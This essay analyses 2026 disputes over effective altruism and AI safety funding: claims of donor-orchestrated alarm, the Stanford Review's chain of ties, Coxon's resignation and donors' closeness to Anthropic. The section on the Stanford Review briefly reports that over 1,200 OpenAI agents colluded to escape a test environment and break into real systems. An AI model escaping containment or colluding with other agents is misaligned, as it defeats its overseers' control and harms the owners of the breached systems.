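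Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of labs and institutes. Researchers in both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak regulation, though often for different reasons. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that helps someone challenge a computer's decision, while a safety researcher wants to find a fault before the system does damage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with these shared problems and leaving the deeper moral disagreements for later. They also found that safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts, but this may be because AI writing tools make all abstracts sound alike.

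Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that a model could pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. A filter that stopped more attacks by blocking more African American English would fail. They also want conferences to hold sessions for papers co-written by technical and social scientists, and suggest using interpretability to look for bias inside models.

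Sharing the word "safety" has its own risks. Wang points out that people can use the word to cooperate without agreeing on what it means, as they did on Biden's order, which covered both civil rights and biological weapons. Silva and Oduro don't want safety researchers to take over the study of race and conduct it on their own terms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that compromise can weaken regulation and that confrontation may sometimes work better.

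They leave funding out of their analysis but ask how to create "funding-neutral spaces" for joint work. That will be difficult, because many ethics researchers would distrust a programme that Coefficient paid for. The Packard Foundation might be a more acceptable funder, since it supports METR and is also one of the ten foundations behind Humanity AI.

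## The argument that alarm about AI is organised by donors

AI ethics researchers think this network funds work on the wrong dangers, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, thinks its money created the alarm about AI. In November 2025 he blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". In Fortune's (2025) summary of his claim, this complex is a shadow network of effective altruist billionaires, with Bankman-Fried among its funders.

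Sacks has the sum about right. In millions of dollars, Coefficient Giving's AI grants up to 2023, in 2024 and in 2025, plus what Tallinn's fund gave through 2025 (mostly for AI), come to:

330 + 168 + 351 + 152 ≈ 1,000

Bankman-Fried fits the theory less well, because his Future Fund lasted only nine months. The donors also publish most of their grants, which a covert network would be unlikely to do. So far, Sacks has mainly shown that the donors fund many of the people who warn about AI. To show a plot, he would need evidence that the donors planned the warnings.

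### The campaign of September 2026

Ten months later, the Trump administration was promoting the theory. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about AI, and within about a week Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. Trump replied that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) collected these attacks. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) found that the administration was deliberately casting effective altruists as the enemy.

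A political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House wrote a memo that circulated there the following week. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo says the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It names Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the network, and calls their ties to it "the Anthropic knot". It also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting any of them to Dario Amodei.

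The memo caricatures ideas that effective altruists really hold. MacAskill's definition counts a stranger's wellbeing as much as a neighbour's, most of the people GiveWell's charities help are foreigners, and some members worry about the welfare of shrimp. Compact, a magazine hostile to the movement, makes the same objection more seriously. It argues that people's duties come from their lives and attachments, and that effective altruism treats a parent's preference for their own child as an evolutionary defect. This is an old dispute in moral philosophy. In practice, the movement's main pledge is to give away a tenth of one's income, which leaves the rest for family. The dispute also has little to do with AI, since people who put their own children first still want them protected from AI that could kill them.

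### What the critics stand to gain

Trump's officials have several reasons to want the alarm discredited. They fear that regulation would help China catch up, according to Nolan and Forlini, and that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI shares have pushed up. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. The Pentagon also quarrelled with Anthropic over the limits the company set on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

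Sacks has a financial interest as well. The New York Times reported in late 2025 that he held stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI, though he denied any conflict of interest. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that super PACs with money from Meta and from people at OpenAI were using the word "doomers" in April, months before the government's campaign. The PACs accused the AI safety community of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

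Some critics are Democrats. One Democratic donor, who had also invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists say about AI safety is "bullshit". These interests are a reason to check the critics' evidence carefully, but they don't make the critics wrong, just as Tallinn's Anthropic shares don't make him wrong about extinction.

### The Stanford Review's investigation

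The most detailed evidence for the theory comes from Wang, whose article appeared in the Stanford Review on 29 October. The Review is a conservative student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded and Sacks once edited. Wang alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown, and says they exploited three events:

- **The Hugging Face incident.** On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's experimental agents had worked together to escape a test environment and had broken into real systems.
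- **"Pacing the Frontier".** On 28 July employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development. Wang counts 1,300 signatures.
- **Coxon's resignation** six weeks later.

Nobody in the movement needed to arrange the first of these, a hack that OpenAI's agents carried out and OpenAI helped disclose. At the time, OpenAI's president was paying for the main political campaign against strict AI rules. Wang finds it suspicious that Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, two congressmen who had received donations from Anthropic's staff, introduced bills just two days later. But Lieu's press release gave the hack as the reason for his bill, and Obernolte's bill was a new version of an existing one.

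"Premeditated" is true in the weak sense that people who wanted a slowdown already had proposals ready when the hack drew attention to them. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) described a plan for an international slowdown on 9 July, twelve days before the disclosure. Campaigners for gun control or flood defences also promote proposals they have already prepared after a disaster.

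The letter certainly had organisers, since it thanks two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, for their support. Wang follows a chain of ties from Guidelight back to Bankman-Fried:

| Link | Support for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The letter to Guidelight | The letter names Guidelight | None |
| Guidelight to Page Hedley | Hedley is one of its leaders | None |
| Hedley to Longview Philanthropy | Hedley was a director there from 2024 to 2025 | Hedley left before the letter appeared |
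| Longview to the FTX Future Fund | The fund gave Longview $17.9 million | FTX went bankrupt at least 13 months before Hedley joined Longview |

Every link in the chain is real, but the dates make it useless as evidence of influence. Bankman-Fried's money would have had to affect Hedley through an organisation Hedley had not yet joined, and then affect a letter published after Hedley had left that organisation.

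Wang has better evidence about Hedley, who joined the EA Forum in 2015 and was a speaker at the movement's San Francisco conference the following year. These facts strongly suggest that Hedley was part of the movement ten years ago, whether or not Hedley accepts the label now. Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, but that is weak evidence of organised alarm, because the institute's tournament produced one of the sceptics' strongest figures.

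The case against Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, is weaker. Wang points out that Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, and calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist" without giving evidence. Crawford leads a separate movement that promotes technological and economic progress. In 2021 he asked EA Forum readers to help him work out where his movement and theirs disagreed, which suggests that he did not consider himself an effective altruist.

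Wang also says Adler donated to a super PAC in the Public First network, which Wang describes as primarily funded by Anthropic. Anthropic probably supplied less than half of Public First Action's money, and barred it from spending the gifts on elections. Even if Anthropic had supplied all the money, Adler's donation wouldn't mean that Anthropic had given him anything or told him what to do.

Hedley and Adler both used to work at OpenAI. Their jobs there explain how they know people at AI companies at least as well as any connection to a donor does.

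The number of signatures is also hard to explain by membership of the movement. Fewer than 45 people from Anthropic and its four main rivals registered for the San Francisco EA Global conference in February 2026, and Wang's figure of 1,300 is about 29 times that. Many effective altruists skip the conference. But if all the signatories were effective altruists, about 28 in 29 of them would have skipped it, which is probably too high a share.

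### Why short chains of ties prove little

A person who has worked in AI safety for a few years easily has 50 ties, counting colleagues, funders, housemates and co-authors. If each of those people also has 50, two steps can reach up to:

50 × 50 = 2,500 people

The whole field has only about 1,100 full-time jobs. The 2,500 will include many of the same people several times, so suppose instead that everyone's 50 ties go to random members of a field of 1,100. The chance that two people have no contact in common is then roughly:

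(1 − 50/1,100)^50 ≈ 0.10

About 90% of pairs would share at least one contact. Clustering in real friendships lowers the figure, but Wang raises it by also counting past employers, their donors and gifts to the same super PAC.

This limits how much a chain can prove. Say that an investigator would certainly find a chain of two ties between a donor and a letter's organiser if the donor had planned the letter, and would find one 90% of the time if the donor had nothing to do with it. Finding the chain then multiplies the odds of a plan by:

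1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

Someone who began with odds of one to ten should end up at about 1.1 to ten. Looking for longer chains gives even weaker evidence, because they turn up more often by chance.

Tracing links through donors and colleagues also connects the accusers to AI safety. Thiel co-founded the Stanford Review, which published the investigation, and gave money to MIRI, the oldest institute in AI safety. The newspaper is therefore two steps from MIRI, as is Sacks, who worked with Thiel at PayPal. These links don't show that MIRI runs the Stanford Review.

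### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought researchers saw the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate under this competitive pressure, not fake.

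People still at Anthropic largely agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, tells a different story. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI and thinks that fears of extinction are overblown. In his view the public heard about a programmer who took fright at his own work, when Coxon was really a long-time "doomer" who joined the companies to change them and then picked his moment to leave. Goertzel relies mainly on these points:

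- In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds.
- In 2022 he received $20,159 from a scholarship programme at Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.
- 80,000 Hours has long advised people to take jobs at AI companies and influence them from within.
- Coxon told Time that he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027".

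The scholarship is the strongest of these links. It was for people who wanted to improve the long-term future, so Coxon had probably thought about longtermism before he worked on large models, and newspapers could reasonably have mentioned the scholarship. Goertzel concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip at this point", because he has it from another organisation's reading of tax filings. The Newspeak House link is much weaker, since a fellow of a college need not share the views of all its donors.

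None of this shows that anyone planned the resignation. Goertzel writes that the timing "probably" was no coincidence, but cites no message or witness. He accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt, and mentions that Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares vested. A person can plan a resignation for maximum effect without a donor's help. Coxon does not seem to have answered Goertzel publicly.

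The size of the audience is also a poor sign of orchestration. According to paddo, Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as the 2024 thread in which Jan Leike, a head of alignment at OpenAI, announced his resignation. The same donors and forums existed in 2024, so a standard playbook can't explain the difference. The Hugging Face break-in and Hubinger's reply probably explain more of it.

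Coxon accused Anthropic of recklessness about ten weeks before the company sold shares to the public. It would also have been odd for these donors to arrange this, since a high share price would probably benefit Tallinn and the causes Moskovitz supports.

Goertzel himself was once director of research at the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. That job is a closer tie to AI safety than a fellowship at Newspeak House, but it did not make him a "doomer".

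### What evidence of coordination looks like

Records that could settle the matter include a draft of the letter with a donor's edits, a grant that depended on a public statement, and messages asking people to promote Coxon's thread before he posted it. Nobody seems to have published any. Private messages rarely become public, so the lack of published ones is only moderate evidence that none exist.

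An investigation of the other side, though, shows that such evidence can be found. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published on 16 November, reports that more than 80 influencers on X were likely paid to promote articles about AI, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The links in their posts passed through one tracking address, with a code for each influencer and each campaign. Many led to pages with "urban_legend" in the address, and Urban Legend is a marketing firm that pays influencers by the click. One post openly advertised Build American AI, a group with ties to Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group with links to Sacks.

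Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that is often at odds with AI companies. Model Republic's evidence has gaps, since the firm declined to comment and most of the posts don't reveal a client, but anyone can check the links. Three of the promoted articles favoured caution about AI, so somebody may also have paid to promote that view, on a much smaller scale.

AI safety donors pay for videos and reporters, mostly in the open. If they also controlled what people in the field say, those people would probably agree more about what to ask for. Geoffrey Irving, whose alignment group Resolution received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, accused Scott Alexander in November of misrepresenting the case for one company pausing on its own. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) argues that a company could stop training new models and start again if no other company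 followed. Amodei opposes a pause altogether. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, replied for the AI Futures Project that AI research should pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China.

They all want slower progress than Trump does, so they could still share a loose common cause despite their disagreements. But those disagreements make it unlikely that they are all following a single script.

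### How the movement replied

Peter Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, mostly answers the attack on the movement's character. He credits GiveWell with directing $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, and contrasts this with Trump's cuts to foreign aid. That is a good reply to "shrimp over families", but it doesn't address who organised the warnings. The movement's supporters and critics agree more than they admit about how much it mattered. Singer claims some influence for it, writing that effective altruists "inspired" the heads of AI companies to call for a slowdown. Nadav Brandes, the geneticist at the New York conference, told AFP that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today.

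Zachary Robinson took a softer line in the AFP report on eNCA, saying that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to honestly misunderstand them and that the movement should explain itself better. By then the New York Post had called it a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller "The AI Doomsday Cartel".

Olvera points out that William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its arguments disappointing. The 2025 book, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, is the best-known statement of the view that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. MacAskill criticised it publicly a year before the government attacked the movement for spreading alarm about AI.

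Olvera also concedes that, after many conversations, she suspects some of the loudest people privately think the danger is smaller than they say, and express certainty to make others act. If she is right, some of the alarm is exaggerated. That would help the critics, but it would not show that donors directed the exaggeration.

### Whether the alarm needed donors

Some scientists, from Turing onwards, have worried about intelligent machines without any money from these donors. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and has no known grant from them. Altman also joined the call for a slowdown, and the donors are even less likely to have recruited him, since two directors with ties to the movement had helped to dismiss him.

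Surveys of researchers are less independent than they look. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster was 5%. Most of the respondents have nothing to do with effective altruism, but AI Impacts, which ran the survey, depends on the same donors. For anyone seeking evidence from wholly outside the network, the survey is therefore less reliable than Hinton's views.

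The public is even more worried. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and add that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the government began its campaign. Singer cites a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two-thirds of respondents were concerned about how fast AI is developing. These polls suggest that Trump was wrong to hope ridicule would calm people down, but they don't refute Sacks, because a successful plot would also produce widespread alarm.

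In 2015, when Open Philanthropy was just beginning to fund work on AI, Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. By early 2023 the figure was 55%. Most of the worry therefore predates most of the donors' funding. The donors may have contributed to the rise, since reading a few headlines about extinction makes people somewhat more worried, but ChatGPT also came out in that period.

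Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans, half of Italians and nearly half of Brazilians and Greeks were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. These donors spend very little in Italy, Brazil or Greece. The question was about AI in general, so it can't show how many of those people were thinking of extinction.

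Few people were thinking about effective altruism. Singer cites The Economist's finding that most people who know the movement's principles support it, but Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that under 3% of American adults had heard of it and could roughly describe it. The government's campaign has presumably raised that share since then.

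## The argument that the movement is too close to AI companies to restrain them

Several critics think effective altruists have too many jobs, friends and shares in the AI industry to restrain it. One is Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a worldwide pause in developing the most advanced AI. She says that the field's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, refuses to fund PauseAI US because the donor serves Anthropic's interests. Her account conflicts with David Sacks's belief that donors want to spread as much alarm about AI as possible, since PauseAI US would be an obvious group for such donors to fund.

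### Whether effective altruists would hand the future to AI

In the article that AI Frontiers published on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams argues that the movement is too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. The closeness is easy to document, since people near the movement supplied most of Anthropic's early money and all five of the company's first trustees had ties to the movement. It is much harder to show that the movement is willing to hand the future to AI.

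Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, makes a related case about utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. Greaves and MacAskill's two estimates of the number of future lives, a cautious 10¹⁴ and a main estimate of 10²⁴, show how such reasoning could work. Suppose a utilitarian could trade a safe human future of 10¹⁴ lives for a gamble that produces either 10²⁴ happy lives, mostly not human, or nothing. If *q* is the chance of success, the gamble has the higher expected value when:

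q × 10²⁴ > 10¹⁴, so q > 10⁻¹⁰

A chance of one in ten billion would be enough to justify the gamble. Greaves and MacAskill themselves worry about this fanaticism, so accepting longtermism does not commit anyone to such a gamble.

The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. A ten-year delay would shorten a million-year future by only 0.001%, so a utilitarian who wanted a cosmos of happy machines should wait if that made success even slightly more likely. Utilitarians have reason to race mainly if they expect somebody worse to win otherwise, and Anthropic uses a similar argument to defend building advanced models.

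Hendrycks would need something like a survey of the companies' staff to show that people there think like this. The idea also exists outside effective altruism. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over.

### Why Coefficient turned PauseAI US down

Elmore was an effective altruist for a decade, first as an organiser at Harvard and then at Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, turned her down in 2023. She put this down to "political reasons" in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the donation election*. A year later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she accused the funder of lying to her because "they serve Anthropic's interests". The two explanations are compatible, but she cites no document or witness for the second.

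She can point to a real conflict of interest. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser ran Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance while sitting on Anthropic's board, and a worldwide pause would have stopped Anthropic's main business. That gave him a reason to avoid the grant, whether or not it affected the decision.

In late 2024, Coefficient's staff replied in general terms to complaints of this kind. They decline the vast majority of the proposals they see, often because another funder is a better fit, and they say most guesses about their reasons are wrong. They have funded hundreds of people who disagree with them on fundamentals, including some who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. Some grantees propose rules that nearly every leading AI company opposes. The staff member who wrote the reply also thought that the companies' precautions were inadequate and that grantees criticised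 the companies too rarely.

This is good evidence that a grantee can attack AI companies and keep its funding. It doesn't explain why Coefficient refused this group. Funders rarely publish their reasons, so outsiders can't check Elmore's explanation.

A reader who replied to Elmore offered another plausible explanation, that people simply disagreed about how well a pause campaign would work, how much safety research is possible inside companies and how likely a catastrophe is. But Elmore thinks effective altruists dismiss a pause largely because they would lose their reputation with the industry and their access to it if they supported one.

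Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the reluctance to an older belief in the field that a small group of very clever people could save the world quietly, and that publicity might start a race. The belief predates Anthropic, so Anthropic's money can't have created it. But keeping quiet would now suit Anthropic's shareholders, and the belief gives donors a respectable reason to do so.

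### The critics on the left

Jacobin calls the movement "a playground and safety net" for a privileged few, and argues that AI safety fails the movement's own test for choosing causes. It says the problem isn't tractable, because nobody has a reliable plan for making AI safe, and isn't neglected, because the field includes a company worth $1.5 trillion.

Neither point works as it stands. Tractability depends on how much progress more money would buy, and research on many cancers would also look intractable if donors insisted on seeing a cure before funding it. Anthropic's value mostly reflects what investors expect it to earn from selling AI, and the $541 million that specialist safety donors gave in 2025 is less than 0.04% of that value.

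Jacobin has a better argument, which is that much safety research also makes AI more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards those they prefer. That research helped turn language models into products people would pay for. A donor who funds similar work may therefore be subsidising the companies they worry about. Donors could reply that the companies would have done the research anyway, but in that case the grant achieved little.

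Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. The movement has told some people that getting rich can be a good deed, and Bankman-Fried built his career on that advice. But "hoarding" poorly describes Moskovitz and Tuna, who have given away billions. It may yet fit Anthropic's founders, who can revoke their pledges.

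Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its IPO to bring the movement billions. The forecast is reasonable, but the description would have fitted Anthropic better in its early years than it does now, when the company has thousands of employees and a trust that includes a former chair of the Federal Reserve.

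Some cynics go further and treat the companies' warnings about AI as a sales technique, or as a way to get rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control at 10% or more. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, relies on the same donors as the rest of the field, but the leaders' old statements are hard to dismiss. Alexander's evidence doesn't address the possibility that sincere people still go easy on a friend's company.

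### How separate donors could end up agreeing

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, the 2026 essay on the movement's forum, explains how this could happen without anyone giving an instruction. "Moloch" is Alexander's name for a trap in which competitors each act sensibly and together produce a result that none of them wanted. The essay describes four steps:

1. Effective altruists decide that AI safety is a top cause, and some of them take jobs at AI companies.
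2. A few of the companies, above all Anthropic, become extremely valuable and make their staff rich.
3. The staff give some of the money away, with help from advisers and funds that the movement built.
4. These donors share an employer, friends, sources of information and a financial interest, so they tend to like the same groups. Groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business grow, and groups that want to stop it struggle.

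A standard formula shows how much shared opinions matter. If there are *n* donors and the correlation between any two donors' opinions is *r*, they bring about as many independent opinions as this number of unconnected donors:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 1,000 donors and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent donors is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. If the correlation is only 0.05, it is about 20. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but a thousand newly rich employees could easily add less variety to the field than a dozen donors from other industries.

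A reader of the essay pointed out that the selection starts earlier, when Anthropic hires people, because those who think nobody should build such systems mostly don't apply.

The essay concedes that the argument's weakest step is inferring capture from similar tastes, since a community that pays for work it believes in isn't necessarily corrupt. The essay's test is whether a group could still publish a finding that threatened the interests of donors it depends on. By that standard, a drug company's funding of the institute that evaluates its drugs is a problem even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest.

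### What has happened to the predictions

The essay makes three predictions for the next five years, which gives them until 2031:

| Prediction | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Money from Anthropic shares exceeds 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits | Probably not yet true |
| Groups that have recommended binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than the field | Weakly supported by one small group |
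| METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR finds substantial money from governments or outside the industry | Too early to check |

Specialist safety donors expect to give about $1,780 million in 2026. Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons account for $500 million of this. Even if all of that $500 million came from Anthropic shares, it would be 28% of the total. For Anthropic shares to fund 40% of the total, Coefficient would have to give another $212 million from them.

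Anthropic money's share of total giving could rise quickly after spring 2027, when most employees become free to sell or give away the bulk of their shares. If other donors keep giving $1,780 million a year, Anthropic money would reach 40% of the total at about $1.2 billion a year, which is only 1.6% of the roughly $76 billion in estimated staff pledges and matching shares. The first prediction will therefore probably come true, but that would be weak evidence of capture, because the argument already assumes a large inflow of Anthropic money.

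The second prediction is more informative. Specialist donors' giving should grow 3.3-fold from 2025 to 2026. Elmore planned a budget of $440,000, about the same as the year before, and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026, which would be only 2.3 times her budget. One group with a staff of three isn't enough evidence to settle the question, and a fair test would include the groups that lobby for binding laws without asking for a pause.

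The prediction about METR is flawed because METR refuses donations from employees of AI companies, and that rule could be the reason if its budget lags behind.

The essay also states that its argument would be proved wrong if more than half the money came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. Whether the first condition already holds depends on whether Moskovitz's money counts as coming from outside the industry, since his fortune began with Facebook, now Meta, which develops AI. The second has not clearly been met, because California's SB 53 is binding but required Anthropic to do little that it wasn't already doing.

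### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet is racing to build it first. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories six days later.

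The signatories have little else in common:

| Background | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI safety and campaigns for a pause | Max Tegmark, Nate Soares, Holly Elmore |
| Critics of the movement and AI ethicists | Émile Torres, Rumman Chowdhury |
| Accelerationists and open-source developers | Guillaume Verdon, George Hotz, Thomas Wolf |
| Academics | Steven Pinker, Judea Pearl, Oliver Hart, Peter Scholze |

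Verdon founded effective accelerationism, a movement for building AI as fast as possible, which has helped spread the idea that AI should succeed humanity. Hendrycks warns against that idea, yet he organised a statement with Verdon, one of the people who did most to promote it. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks's explanation that the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything" but see the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is good for everyone.

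Constantin also reports three charges that the center made alongside the statement:

- **Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as an advantage.** Both can be sincere if Anthropic thinks someone will build it anyway, but investors still have a reason to prefer speed.
- **In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy.** Anthropic did drop its commitments to pause on its own. It argued that a company that stops alone leaves the field to less careful ones.
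- **It has lobbied to weaken safety bills.** Anthropic did get California's SB 1047 narrowed in 2024, although it later endorsed SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked draft of the company's own federal bill was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

The organisers have interests too. Hendrycks advises Anthropic's competitor xAI, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded it. PauseAI has considered a similar danger in its own funding. Its policy is to ask anyone giving more than £10,000 about major financial interests in AI, partly in case a donor wants the group to attack Anthropic but not OpenAI.

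The organisers' funding is the most surprising part. Coefficient is the Center for AI Safety's main funder, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists both the center and its lobbying arm. Moskovitz and Tallinn, the donors behind most of that money, were among Anthropic's first investors. Geoffrey Irving also signed, although he co-founded Resolution, which received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell started with Open Philanthropy's help, signed too.

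People who depend on this network's money therefore can attack Anthropic in public, when it would hurt the company most. If Coefficient punishes them, its grants over the next few years should show it. However, none of the roughly 90 names displayed on the site belongs to anyone who lists METR, Redwood Research, GovAI, Epoch AI or Coefficient as an affiliation. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to do its reviews, but some staff at these organisations may simply think the statement is wrong. The pattern could mean that working with a company makes people more careful about criticising it, or that people who think well of Anthropic are more willing to work with it.

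### What groups that want a halt receive

| Group | What it does | Known funding |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | Campaigns for a worldwide pause | Planned budget of $440,000 |
| MIRI | Campaigns for an international halt | $1.6 million recommended by Tallinn's fund in 2025; about $12 million from Open Philanthropy from 2016 to 2020, mostly for research |
| Redwood Research | Studies how to control AI models; investigated OpenAI's agents for OpenAI | $36 million from Coefficient |
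| METR | Tests companies' models and reviews their risk reports | About $17 million through the Audacious Project; $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded |

Coefficient's grants to Redwood would fund PauseAI US for about 80 years. Part of the funding gap has innocent causes: research on advanced models needs expensive staff and computers, a group of three people could not sensibly spend $36 million, and American law limits how much charities may lobby.

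None of these explains why Coefficient gave Elmore's campaign nothing. Elmore's whole budget is about an eighth of 1% of what Coefficient gave for AI in 2025, so Coefficient could easily afford to fund the campaign even if it was unlikely to succeed. Its staff must either expect the campaign to do very little good, or some harm, or have a reason they haven't given.

Tallinn's giving is the best evidence against Elmore's explanation. He led Anthropic's first funding round, yet his fund supports MIRI, and Elmore has named both the fund and the Future of Life Institute among her funders. Owning Anthropic shares evidently doesn't stop a donor from funding people who want to shut the company down. But Coefficient had closer personal ties to Anthropic than Tallinn's investment alone would create, so the comparison doesn't fully clear Coefficient.

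Groups that want a halt still get little from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the fund recommended 86% of its 2025 money, about $29.5 million, for AI. Roughly 5% of that AI money was for MIRI, which wants a halt. The fund offers some grants as matching pledges, partly to make recipients less dependent on any one donor, and this helps groups that can find other donors.

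Despite its small gifts, PauseAI US has not been independent of large donors either. Elmore once told forum readers that her group had no big funders and that it was "all down to people like you". Manifund's *PauseAI US* page shows withdrawals of $100,000 from around that time, $90,000 of which came from a single gift.

### The case for influence from inside

Tallinn defends his investments by saying they let him argue for caution from close up, and this has some logic. If several companies will build dangerous systems whatever campaigners do, careful people inside them may catch mistakes that outside protesters would never hear about. Insiders also have information that makes their warnings credible, as Jacob Coxon's resignation showed.

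Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with taking bold stands that did it real harm and with a relatively strong safety culture, which he still considers inadequate. But Holden Karnofsky led the policy rewrite that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause, though he was as well placed as anyone from the movement to defend it. He may have been right that the promise was unwise, or he may have come to see things as his employer did. An outsider, and perhaps Karnofsky himself, would find it hard to tell which.

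Carlsmith, who went to Anthropic to work on Claude's character, acknowledges "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives" from accepting shares in the company. Carlsmith planned to live so that leaving would be financially comfortable even if the shares lost their value. A reader asked why someone whose work might lead them to conclude that a model was unsafe to release should take shares at all. Refusing shares would be a stronger safeguard than a private plan to live modestly, because outsiders could check it. It would also cost the employee a lot of money, some of which might have gone to charity.
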